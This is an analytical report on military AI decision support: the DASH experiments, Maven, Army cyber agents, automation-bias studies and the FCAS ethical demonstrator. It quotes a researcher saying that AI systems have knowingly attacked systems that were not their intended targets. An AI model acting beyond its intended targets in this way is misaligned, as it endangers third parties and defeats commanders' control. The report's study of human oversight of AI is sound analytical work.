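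The US Air Force has at least published some figures on quality, from a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained the method in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, make decisions under pressure while software companies watch. The companies then write small programs to do part of the battle managers' mental work.

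The first experiment, in April 2025, dealt with a function called "perceive actionable entity", according to MilitarySpot. This roughly means noticing something that needs a response. In the second, in July, the programs had to match weapons to already identified targets. In the third, they had to produce whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling, reconnaissance and suppression of air defences it would need. Six company teams and one military team wrote software for each of the last two experiments. Canadian and British operators joined the Americans in the third.

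Two accounts of the second experiment differ. One is the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The other is from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team in charge, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Henley gives the official results of the third experiment in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

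| | DASH 2, official account | DASH 2, General Claude | DASH 3, official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, machine | Under 10 seconds | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time, people | Not given | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Number of options | 30 times as many as people | 10, against 3 from people | Not given |
| Quality | "On par" with people | Not all fully workable | Best tools 97% workable, people 48% |

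In one bad plan the general described, the software had chosen a weapon with an infrared seeker without accounting for the cloudy sky, which can blind such a seeker. He said that for the foreseeable future a person would have to check the plans, and that two weeks had been too short to build in proper checks. The official account is more enthusiastic, but it mentions that one tool's recommendations were only 70 per cent valid and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

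These accounts contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Software can be "on par" with people and still make many mistakes if people's own plans are often unworkable. The 48 per cent in the third experiment suggests this is possible, although the task there was harder.

Producing many options is useful only if the software also ranks them well. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, about 90 of those 300 would not be. A crew that spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes per problem, about three times as long as people took to work out their own plans.

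The 97 per cent in the third experiment is a large improvement, but the comparison is between the best tools and typical human performance. Using the average tool, or the best crew, might give a different result. Henley does not report how many plans the organisers graded or by what criteria. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point, so a plan can evidently count as workable and still need editing.

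The result also leaves the general's objection about clouds unresolved, because the organisers could not fully simulate weather and announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but the infrared mistake was a different kind of error, in which the plan left out a relevant fact. At the pace of the Iran campaign, even a 3 per cent error rate would mean about ten unworkable plans a day if nobody caught them.

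A successor called MASH, held in May 2026, combined previously separate tools and included members of the Space Force. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the early trends "strongly mirror" the previous successes but that the analysis was still under way. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports on a further experiment in September. In the 2025 experiments, the tools proposed plans and people chose among them.

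### Agents that act, and a command for drones

Computer networks are the easiest place to let agents execute commands, because a cyber agent's weapon is also software and needs no launcher or pilot. The US Army began with defence. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes a task force that trains agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then lets them work on the Army's own network. People check each agent's work before the agent moves on to the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that no agent had strayed yet and that the command intends to reduce the guardrails gradually.

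The Army is also developing agents for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about a programme code-named ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would find their own way through an opponent's systems and "neutralize" targets, for example by disabling or deleting them. A person would set the task, and the agent would plan and carry out the steps. This is closer to a complete volitive engine than anything Maven is known to do. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, calls such a mandate "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets.

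The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would be a four-star headquarters overseeing the military's scattered drone programmes. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners want to nominate a commander by 7 January and reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new command of this type needs legislation, but the planners write that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not provide it. The command might one day decide how much drones may do without approval, but it does not yet command any forces.

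European forces have partly adopted the American system. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, NATO acquired its own version of Maven for its operational headquarters in March 2025, and Britain agreed a partnership with Palantir on decision-making and targeting that September. Germany, where Koch developed his concept, has been more cautious. Werner (2026), in *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?* ("More Ready for War through AI?"), finds that the Bundeswehr has so far seemed to treat AI as a supplement to traditional weapons and concepts. It has decided to buy loitering munitions, which circle before they strike. Werner argues that new equipment brings large gains only if armed forces also change how they operate and organise themselves.

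| System | Status in December 2026 | Steps it performs | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | In wide use | Proposes; routes orders after a user decides | Its error rate in the Iran war |
| Agent Network | Launched in June 2026 | Proposes | Test results; whether it also prepares orders |
| DASH and MASH tools | Experiments | Propose | Full results of MASH |
| Army's defensive cyber agents | At work on the Army's network, with human checks | Execute narrow tasks | Detailed limits on their actions |
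| ECHOTRIBBLE | In development | Would plan and execute cyberattacks | Most details, apart from leaked documents |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Proposed | None | Its future rules for drones |

### The argument from speed

The case for going further rests on competition. If a rival's software can plan and strike within a minute, a force whose officers approve every step will act too late, so it must automate those steps too or risk defeat. Hegseth's memo describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here presumably means how well a model does what its users want.

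The memo, however, is mostly about how fast the Pentagon adopts and updates software, while the argument for automation is about how fast the software acts in battle. An army could install a better planning tool every month and still have an officer approve every strike.

Seconds do sometimes matter, as they did for the frigate facing a fast missile. The Army likewise wants agents to defend its networks because attackers now use AI too. But ships and Patriot batteries have had automatic firing modes for decades. They often lack reliable identification, and improving it would help whether or not a person approves the shot. In September 2026 the Pentagon was still looking for AI to "cut through the confusion of missile defense", as Peck (2026) writes in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*.

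American planners prepare each day's air missions in a cycle that has lasted 72 hours for decades, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET thinks AI could shorten the cycle, but finds that the main obstacle is access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides and home-made spreadsheets. Removing a senior officer's approval of the finished plan would not improve that access, and it would save little time. Even if the cycle fell to 24 hours, a half-hour review would take only about 2 per cent of it.

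Between these extremes, a short check often takes little time compared with what the software saves. In DASH 3, the software cut planning from about 19 minutes to less than one. If an officer then spent five minutes examining the plan, the force would still save about 13 minutes. That delay might be too long if the target is a missile launcher about to drive away, but it wouldn't matter for a building.

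The Iran war is a first test of whether speed brings success. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July the American commander in the region had told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces, and the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively blocked. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

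One war cannot prove him right, and a slower campaign might have gone no better. Iran is also a poor test of the competitive argument, which is about rivals with similar AI. But the war does show that once a force has struck the targets on its list, faster software can only help if somebody knows what else is worth striking.

The war's worst known error was a strike on its first day that hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170. Media reports citing American officials confirm US involvement and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so Maven's part in the mistake remains uncertain. If the intelligence was out of date, a longer check might have corrected it in a way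 that faster processing could not.

Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on autonomy and AI at CNA, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody checks. AI that only copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. Lewis thinks that checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Maven lets users watch a strike's effects, but a view of a collapsed building may not show that it was a school. Lewis adds that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so developers don't supply them.

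*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the first uses of AI in American targeting in Somalia, under Maven, reduced civilian harm. Harm rose in that period, but this alone does not show that the software caused the rise.

Critics also fear escalation. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in November that rapid technological advances increase this risk. Iran has an obvious interest in the claim, but the danger is easy to see. Suppose two rival navies set their ships to return fire within ten seconds, and one ship mistakes a drone for a missile. The ships could exchange fire several times in the first minute, before either admiral knew how the fighting had started. Each navy might have automated only to keep up with the other, in which case they would have less time to stop a mistake without either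 gaining an advantage in speed.

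## Do operators still exercise judgement when the machine proposes the action?

Maven and the DASH tools leave the decision to a person, so the results depend heavily on how that person handles a proposal. They may accept a machine's bad advice because they don't check it enough, which is automation bias, or reject its good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado showed automation bias, while the crew of the *Vincennes* came closer to algorithm aversion.

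*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled an army truck. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

Both mistakes do more harm when one approval releases many commands. Suppose an officer approves a plan with 20 targets, each with a 98 per cent chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that the plan contains at least one wrong target is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent. The officer would have to find it among 20 plausible entries. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a busy fighter pilot could overlook a civilian aircraft in a list of targets drawn up by a drone's software. An officer who distrusts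 the software and rejects the whole plan avoids this error but almost always cancels at least 17 good assignments, which could be fatal on a frigate under attack.

Better software can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a watchful officer misses a tenth of the errors, so 10 wrong targets get through. If better software makes only 10 errors in 1,000 but a complacent officer misses six of them, six get through. The better software is still safer at that volume, but if its speed leads the force to process 3,000 proposals, 18 wrong targets get through at the same rates, more than with the original software.

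### Experiments with missiles and aircraft

An early experiment concerned a new version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which operators would be able to redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 American students a printed table of missiles and targets and asked them to choose a missile for a target that had just appeared. Each student chose twice, once with symbols that ranked the candidate missiles and once without. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not take into account, which made its first choice wrong.

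The ranking had a large effect on speed (a partial eta squared of 0.374, on a scale from 0 to 1). The students took about as long with a wrong ranking as with a correct one, so the conflicting intelligence apparently did not make them pause. They also gave more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong (p = 0.024), but this is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a correct ranking supplies the answer. A better test would compare a wrong ranking with no ranking on the same problem. Cummings and Guerlain nevertheless chose a cautious design for the next prototype, in which software would find every missile that could reach the target but leave the choice to the operator.

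*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

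Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. But a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

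In the follow-up, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent.

The cadets' military training may explain this, but they were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. However, the difference remained after adjusting for practice scores.

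Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, which would make aversion far more common than bias. These figures probably overstate aversion. They are supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which random advice should do only about half the time. But the calculation includes 516 of the roughly 520 easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice. Many of the apparent rejections were therefore probably cases in which the AI agreed with a cadet who had already answered correctly.

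### Experiments on decisions to strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the largest experiment with serving personnel. It tested 2,015 members of the Israeli military on a detailed replica of an AI targeting system. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

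This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply approve whatever a computer proposes, but it doesn't show that they judge proposals well. A soldier who trusts human analysts too much could trust the AI a little less and still approve too many bad strikes. One reader of *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a security blog post that reprinted the study's abstract, wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

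Simulated drone strikes produced the opposite result. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants first identified targets as enemies or civilian allies on their own, and an AI then agreed or disagreed at random. Its feedback reduced their accuracy by about 20 per cent in both experiments, the first of which involved 135 students. Participants were less willing to change their minds after answering "civilian" than after answering "enemy". They also changed their answers more easily, and felt less confident, when their first answer was wrong.

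*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by an Australian team including Boshuijzen-van Burken and Baker, asked participants in simulated battles whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels hardly influenced their decisions, and made no significant difference in simple situations where participants trusted their own eyes.

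Confidence may explain part of the disagreement, since people who are unsure are easier to influence than people who can see the answer for themselves. If so, the risk of automation bias is greatest when an officer can't check a target independently, for example when software infers from years of phone records that a house belongs to an enemy commander. The Israeli result is a reason not to apply this too broadly, because those participants could not see the answer either and were still reluctant.

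### From the laboratory to operations

As in the experiments, people in real operations probably decide faster with a recommendation, and advice can probably change their minds even after they have made a choice. The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, and armed forces would be unlikely to keep a system with that record. Real errors should be rarer and therefore harder to catch. The experiments also put no lives at risk, and participants had no superior waiting for an answer.

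Participants also made only a few decisions each, rather than hundreds during a long shift. One study of military operators' work, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, examined tiredness directly. People searched for undersea threats with and without software that marked possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. It kept their detection rate from falling when they were tired, but tired participants also became more confident in their false alarms.

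Officers' stated views on AI are a poor substitute for evidence of how they use it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trust AI more when it is used for non-lethal purposes, with some human control and under international oversight. This contradicts the idea that officers defer to machines uncritically, but an officer can sincerely hold these views and still, when tired, fail to notice that a proposed target is wrong.

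Experiments also normally show participants every option, whereas in practice software may have removed some before anyone sees the list. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence journal, contrasts this filtering with ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. The article places more blame on institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty than on the software.

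### The German air force test

In the interview with Ethics and Armed Forces, Rieks described a German air force test of AI in operational planning. The AI had learned from simulated operations and military exercises. Rieks said the operators told him that its suggestion always matched what they would have chosen themselves. He called the test successful, but the result also made him think. In his view, an adviser should sometimes suggest something unexpected, and an AI that only repeats what people would do "doesn't help at all".

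Perfect agreement has at least three possible explanations. The AI may have given advice that experienced officers recognised as good. The officers may have agreed only after seeing the suggestion, when it was easy to believe they would have thought of it themselves. Or the AI may have copied the decisions in its training exercises so well that it added only speed. The third explanation fits Rieks's own worry, but the software would still be useful, because planning the same mission would take a minute instead of 20.

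The air force could find out by giving two groups of officers the same scenarios. One group would write down its choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the other would see the suggestion first. In some scenarios the organisers would secretly replace the suggestion with a plausible but flawed plan, such as one that sends a tanker aircraft within range of enemy missiles. Experts would then grade all the plans without knowing which came from the AI.

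| | If the advice is good | If officers agree only afterwards | If the AI adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices made before seeing the suggestion | Often worse than the AI's | Often different from the AI's | The same as the AI's |
| Response to flawed plans | Officers reject most | Officers accept many | Officers reject most |
| Experts' grades for the AI's plans | Higher than for officers' own plans | No higher | The same |

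The explanations can also both be true. Officers might recognise good advice in familiar scenarios and accept any advice in unfamiliar ones, so the organisers should compare results between the two types of scenario.

The number of scenarios also matters, and Rieks didn't mention it. If officers would disagree with the AI in one case out of ten, a test with ten scenarios would still show perfect agreement 35 per cent of the time. With 30 scenarios, this would fall to about 4 per cent.

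Rieks also saw that an operator may be blamed either way. If the operator follows bad advice, people will ask why someone so experienced trusted the machine, and if the operator rejects the advice and fails, they will ask why nobody used such a great system. He wants the AI to display its level of certainty and the operator always to be able to overrule the AI.

### The Überlingen collision

Rieks cited an air collision near the German town of Überlingen as a case where a person should have left the machine alone. The aircraft that collided on 1 July 2002 were a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner carrying many schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 freighter flying for DHL, though he described them as a Russian transport plane and an American plane. All 71 people on board died.

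According to the German accident investigators' report, a controller in Zurich noticed late that the aircraft were on course to collide and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the two aircraft's automatic collision avoidance systems issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided.

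Rieks is right that the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other if both crews had obeyed their systems. But the controller wasn't overruling a machine, because the first instruction came before the systems' advice and the controller did not know what they had advised. The Tupolev's crew had to choose between the controller's instruction and their system's advice, and the investigators found that the rules for this case were incomplete and partly contradictory. They also criticised the air traffic control company for tolerating a practice that left one controller working alone at night.

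International rules now tell pilots to follow the collision avoidance system if a controller contradicts it. The rule makes sense because the system has a narrow task, both aircraft carry compatible equipment, and an unnecessary climb does little harm. A weapon system has none of these advantages. Enemy aircraft try to deceive it, friendly ones may have broken transponders, and an unnecessary shot can kill a crew. The collision is a better argument for deciding in advance whose instruction takes priority than for always following the machine. If a headquarters orders a drone to turn left and its onboard software commands it to turn right, the people supervising it should already know which command it will follow.

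### Seconds per proposal

Judgement also takes time. If n people each work h hours and share r proposals equally, each proposal gets 3,600 × n × h ÷ r seconds of one person's attention. The table applies this formula to three rates. The first is an illustration by Shereshevsky, who contrasts an AI that produces 50 targets a day with a human process that might find 100 in a year. The other two come from the Iran war.

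| Rate | Assumed staff | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 targets a day | One officer for 8 hours | 9.6 minutes |
| 340 strikes a day, the average over 38 days in Iran | One post, staffed around the clock | 4.2 minutes |
| 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran | One post, staffed around the clock | 86 seconds |

These figures are upper limits, because people take breaks and some targets need much longer than others. The number of approving officers in the Iran war is not public, and planners had probably examined many of the first day's targets well before the war. Still, 86 seconds is hardly enough time to compare a new image with an old one, check the date of the intelligence and look for a school next door.

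The best-known figure concerns Lavender, an Israeli program that scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* quoted by one of Schneier's readers, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war in Gaza, and reports suggested that operators approved some in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. According to a report in the NZ Herald, an intelligence analyst and a senior officer each check recommendations from Israeli targeting software.

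Whatever the true figure, the number of targets alone did not require decisions to be made in 20 seconds. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 targets would take about 6,200 hours, which 26 analysts could complete in a month of eight-hour days. An army with the resources for thousands of strikes can employ that many analysts. Except in emergencies, such as a missile attack on a ship, the time available for each decision therefore depends largely on staffing and on how many proposals the commander wants to act on.

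### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The comparison between cadets and civilians is the best evidence for training, but it is indirect. The cadets were not assigned to West Point at random, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that knowing a little about AI can make people more inclined to follow it than knowing nothing. A short course that mainly teaches soldiers how to operate the software might therefore increase their trust more than their judgement. It would be better to let them practise on cases in which the software is wrong, then show them what they missed. However, CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interface design contributes to bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

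Confidence displays can help only if the stated confidence is accurate. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, although that adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would often be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description was no guide to the accuracy of the advice. The civilians hardly reacted to it. An inaccurate display could therefore mislead well-trained officers more than untrained ones. To prevent this, armed forces would have to check whether proposals marked "90 per cent" are correct nine times out of ten, which requires finding out afterwards what each strike hit.

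Showing the Israeli participants the underlying intelligence removed their reluctance to accept the AI's information, and *Black Box Warfare* concludes that it also made them evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But more acceptance is an improvement only if the additional strikes they approve are justified.

Forced delays have the weakest support because neither the aircraft experiments nor the Tomahawk study tested one. A delay before the "approve" button becomes active would prevent approval by reflex, but the officer might wait for it to end. Extra time did not prevent the mistake aboard the *Vincennes*. A delay is more likely to help if the officer has to use it for a specific check, such as opening the latest image of the target.

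Deciding before seeing the advice does not always protect an operator's judgement, since participants in several experiments did so and still changed good answers. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced an imaginary war in which they had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After they had chosen, their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians. Thirty of the 62 (48 per cent) changed their decision, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 changed again.

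Every group received advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because the researchers asked again. Changing one's mind after hearing a new argument can also be good judgement. But the same adviser argued first for one side and then for the other, and nearly everyone who followed the first recommendation changed their answer again after the second, so their final answers depended heavily on which advice came last.

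None of these experiments compared people who decided first with people who saw the advice immediately, so the benefit of deciding first is unknown. A more certain advantage is the record it produces. If officers wrote down their own choice for a random tenth of proposals before seeing the software's, a force making 340 strikes a day would collect about 240 independent decisions a week. It could then measure how often its officers disagree with the software and how often they change their choice to match it.

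## What can designers build in to keep the commander in control?

How much control a commander keeps depends partly on the engineers. They can make the software display the gaps in its data or check a planned attack against the rules of engagement, and they can stop it from firing automatically outside certain limits. Koch and his colleagues worked out several such features for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European project that lost its central aircraft in June 2026.

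### The Future Combat Air System and its demonstrator

French President Emmanuel Macron and then German Chancellor Angela Merkel launched FCAS in 2017, and Spain later joined. The planned system included a new fighter, drones to fly with it, and a "combat cloud" to connect everything. The cloud matters most for volitive engines because its software was supposed to fuse the data and manage the sensors, radio links and weapons.

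Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault argued for months about control and specifications. Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz then gave up the 100-billion-euro joint fighter project (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). A European source told Reuters that the other parts, including the cloud, might keep the name FCAS. Existing contracts end in 2026 (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*). The German defence minister wants to decide by the end of March 2027 whether to join the British-Italian-Japanese fighter programme or start another European one (Linnemann, 2026, *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*). *After FCAS* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS, argues that a shared digital backbone could be Europe's biggest opportunity because it would connect different aircraft, sensors and weapons.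 The software may therefore continue without the fighter, but its future was still unclear in late 2026.

Airbus commissioned the FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator from Koch's institute and the company DMI Solutions. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* describes its aim as laying the foundations for the certification and ethical approval of FCAS. The demonstrator is a simulator in which the user checks targets that an AI has found.

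*„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* (Koch and Grohs, 2023) presents a scenario set around the Swiss town of Affoltern, where an enemy has gathered batteries of SA-22s, Russian truck-mounted air defence systems. The user's side wants to destroy a power relay station nearby, and a high-flying drone watches the area. The batteries are hard to recognise because crews can cover the weapons with a tarpaulin, and many civilian and friendly military trucks look similar. Some SA-22s are mounted on German-made trucks. A battery needs about five minutes to get ready, but can then launch a missile within four to six seconds of acquiring a target.

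Koch's 2022 paper plans the user's work roughly like this:

1. The drone's sensors search the ground, and recognition software highlights each suspected vehicle with its type and a level of certainty.
2. The user, who plays the drone's sensor operator, selects an object and can open a confirmation dialogue.
3. The dialogue shows an enlarged image that highlights the features the software recognised.
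4. The user can add data from other sources and see which sensor, if any, tipped the balance towards "hostile".
5. The software checks the target against the rules of engagement, as far as fixed algorithms can, and the user confirms the result.

Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues (2023) describe a simpler version in *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*. Their screen shows a synthetic video in which the software has marked four objects as air defence systems. The user has three buttons to confirm a detection, reject it or mark it for further investigation. A heatmap next to the video shows which parts of the image mattered most for the classification. Osswald and colleagues do not mention the comparison of sensors or the check against the rules of engagement.

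Koch also wanted users to try the task with and without the AI, which would have shown whether it helps. The demonstrator collects users' reactions, but Osswald and colleagues report none, and there seems to be no published study of its users. So nobody outside the project can tell whether the dialogue helps people catch mistakes.

Some of the demonstrator's gaps are visible without a study. The dialogue covers only objects that the software has found, so it cannot help with an SA-22 that the software missed. Koch notes that only the AI designated targets at that stage, and that some might consider this unethical. According to his 2024 essay, the project had by then examined only the "observe" and "orient" steps. The demonstrator therefore covers the cognitive engine but stops before a volitive engine would start issuing commands.

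### Showing what the picture leaves out

Koch uses the term "reflective assistance" for functions that help people judge whether the situation picture matches the actual situation. He lists many ways the picture can be wrong. Sensors fail and programmers make mistakes. Recognition software can show objects that don't exist or overlook ones that do, and an enemy can take over a sensor and feed in false data. Koch wants the system to detect such faults and compensate for them, which he calls "Artificial Self-criticism".

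One fault on the list is "data incest", which can occur when a single observation arrives by two routes and the software counts it twice. Suppose half the vehicles in an area are military, and a drone's report raises the probability that one particular vehicle is military to 90 per cent. If the same report arrives again through another headquarters and the software treats it as independent, the probability rises to almost 99 per cent, although nobody has seen anything new. A good display would show that both reports came from the same camera.

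Reflective assistance might also have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. An on-screen warning that their battery lacked the codes for one identification mode would have shown them that the missing reply was weaker evidence of a hostile aircraft than it seemed.

However, software can only report faults that it can detect. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, imagines a ground robot whose software is 95 per cent confident that it has found an enemy truck. That figure describes how well the image fits the model, which may differ from how likely it is that the truck exists. In fog the software may mistake every vehicle for a truck, and an enemy could fool it with cardboard wheels. Devitt doubts that an AI can reliably recognise when it has become untrustworthy, and says the problem may be unsolvable in general.

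Partial checks are still useful. The software can measure visibility, and it can compare the camera's result with that of the radar, which cardboard probably would not fool. Devitt recommends combining independent sources, but warns that a creative enemy may plant false evidence for several sensors at once.

Koch also calls full explainability "an unfulfillable promise", because a learned model contains far too many numbers for anyone to understand directly. At best, he writes, explainable AI methods turn a black box into a grey one. The demonstrator produces its heatmap with one such method, LIME, which alters parts of an image many times, observes how the classification changes and fits a simpler model to the results. If the heatmap highlights the driver's cab, the user has good reason to doubt the classification, because civilian trucks have the same cab. But if it highlights a long shape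 under a tarpaulin, the user still doesn't know whether the tarpaulin hides missiles or pipes.

Before a mission, Koch wants soldiers to practise with grey boxes in a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the system, rather than exclude models that nobody can explain from attacks. This is reasonable if the practice includes cases in which the software is wrong. The lack of an explanation also affects only part of the command chain. A log can record exactly which rule the software applied, what value it gave a ship and who set a threshold. Engineers who can't explain the classifier can still measure its error rate and explain everything the system does with its output.

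### Which rules can software check?

"Normative assistance" checks options against norms, in particular the rules of engagement. Koch wants this check to be automatic and practically instant. If soldiers choose an option that breaks a rule, the system has to inform them, but Koch does not write that it should stop them. In his 2022 paper, he proposes starting with software that handles the simple rules and lets users see the information behind each result. A person would handle the complex rules, although Koch expects the software to take over more of them as operators come to trust it.

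Koch draws on comments by the German lawyer Tassilo Singer to separate the rules that engineers can code from those they can't. The example in the first row of this table is invented.

| Rule | Can software apply it? | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Do not attack inside this area | Yes | The boundary, and a reliable position |
| Attack combatants, not civilians | Partly, with a numerical threshold | The threshold, and tests of the classifier |
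| Do not cause excessive civilian harm (proportionality) | No | The judgement itself |
| Choose between conflicting values | No | The judgement itself |

Koch thinks engineers can translate a large part of the rules used at the tactical level. Proportionality is different because it requires someone to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. Software might estimate that four people live next to the relay station and that a strike has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, but it has no formula for deciding whether four lives are too many. As Devitt explains, commanders are legally expected to make this assessment themselves, and are judged by what a reasonable commander would have done.

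An army could use a fixed cap on civilian harm as an additional limit, as long as a person still judges the attacks it allows. For example, software can check a rule that forbids any attack that would probably harm more than two civilians. But because the rule doesn't account for what an attack would achieve, it would allow one that kills two civilians to destroy an unimportant fuel truck, and forbid one that kills three to save a town.

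Participants at a meeting of the project's expert panel asked whether an AI has to understand a rule or only comply with it (FCAS Forum, *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting*, 2023). For simple rules, compliance may be enough if the data are correct. If the rules of engagement forbid attacks within 500 metres of a hospital, for example, the software can measure the distance to every hospital on its map without understanding what a hospital is. But if doctors set up a field hospital last night and it isn't on the map, the software will approve a strike next to it, whereas a soldier who understands the rule would recognise the tents as a hospital.

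The display should list the rules that the software checked, the age of the data it used and the rules it left to the user. A green tick alone would suggest that the attack is lawful, when the software has only found no conflict with the rules it contains.

### What a 98 per cent threshold means

Koch codes the distinction between combatants and civilians as a minimum probability that the target is a combatant, below which the system can't attack automatically. He concedes that such a number might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable.

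If the software's probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 98 per cent at least limits civilian targets to about two in 100 on average. Many targets will score higher, so the real share should be lower. But at the Iran campaign's rate of 340 strikes a day, two in 100 could still mean almost seven civilian targets a day. The threshold could also be lower. Koch cites a military reporting scale in which "probable" means anything above 90 per cent, so a rule that allowed attacks on "probable" combatants would accept up to ten civilian targets in 100.

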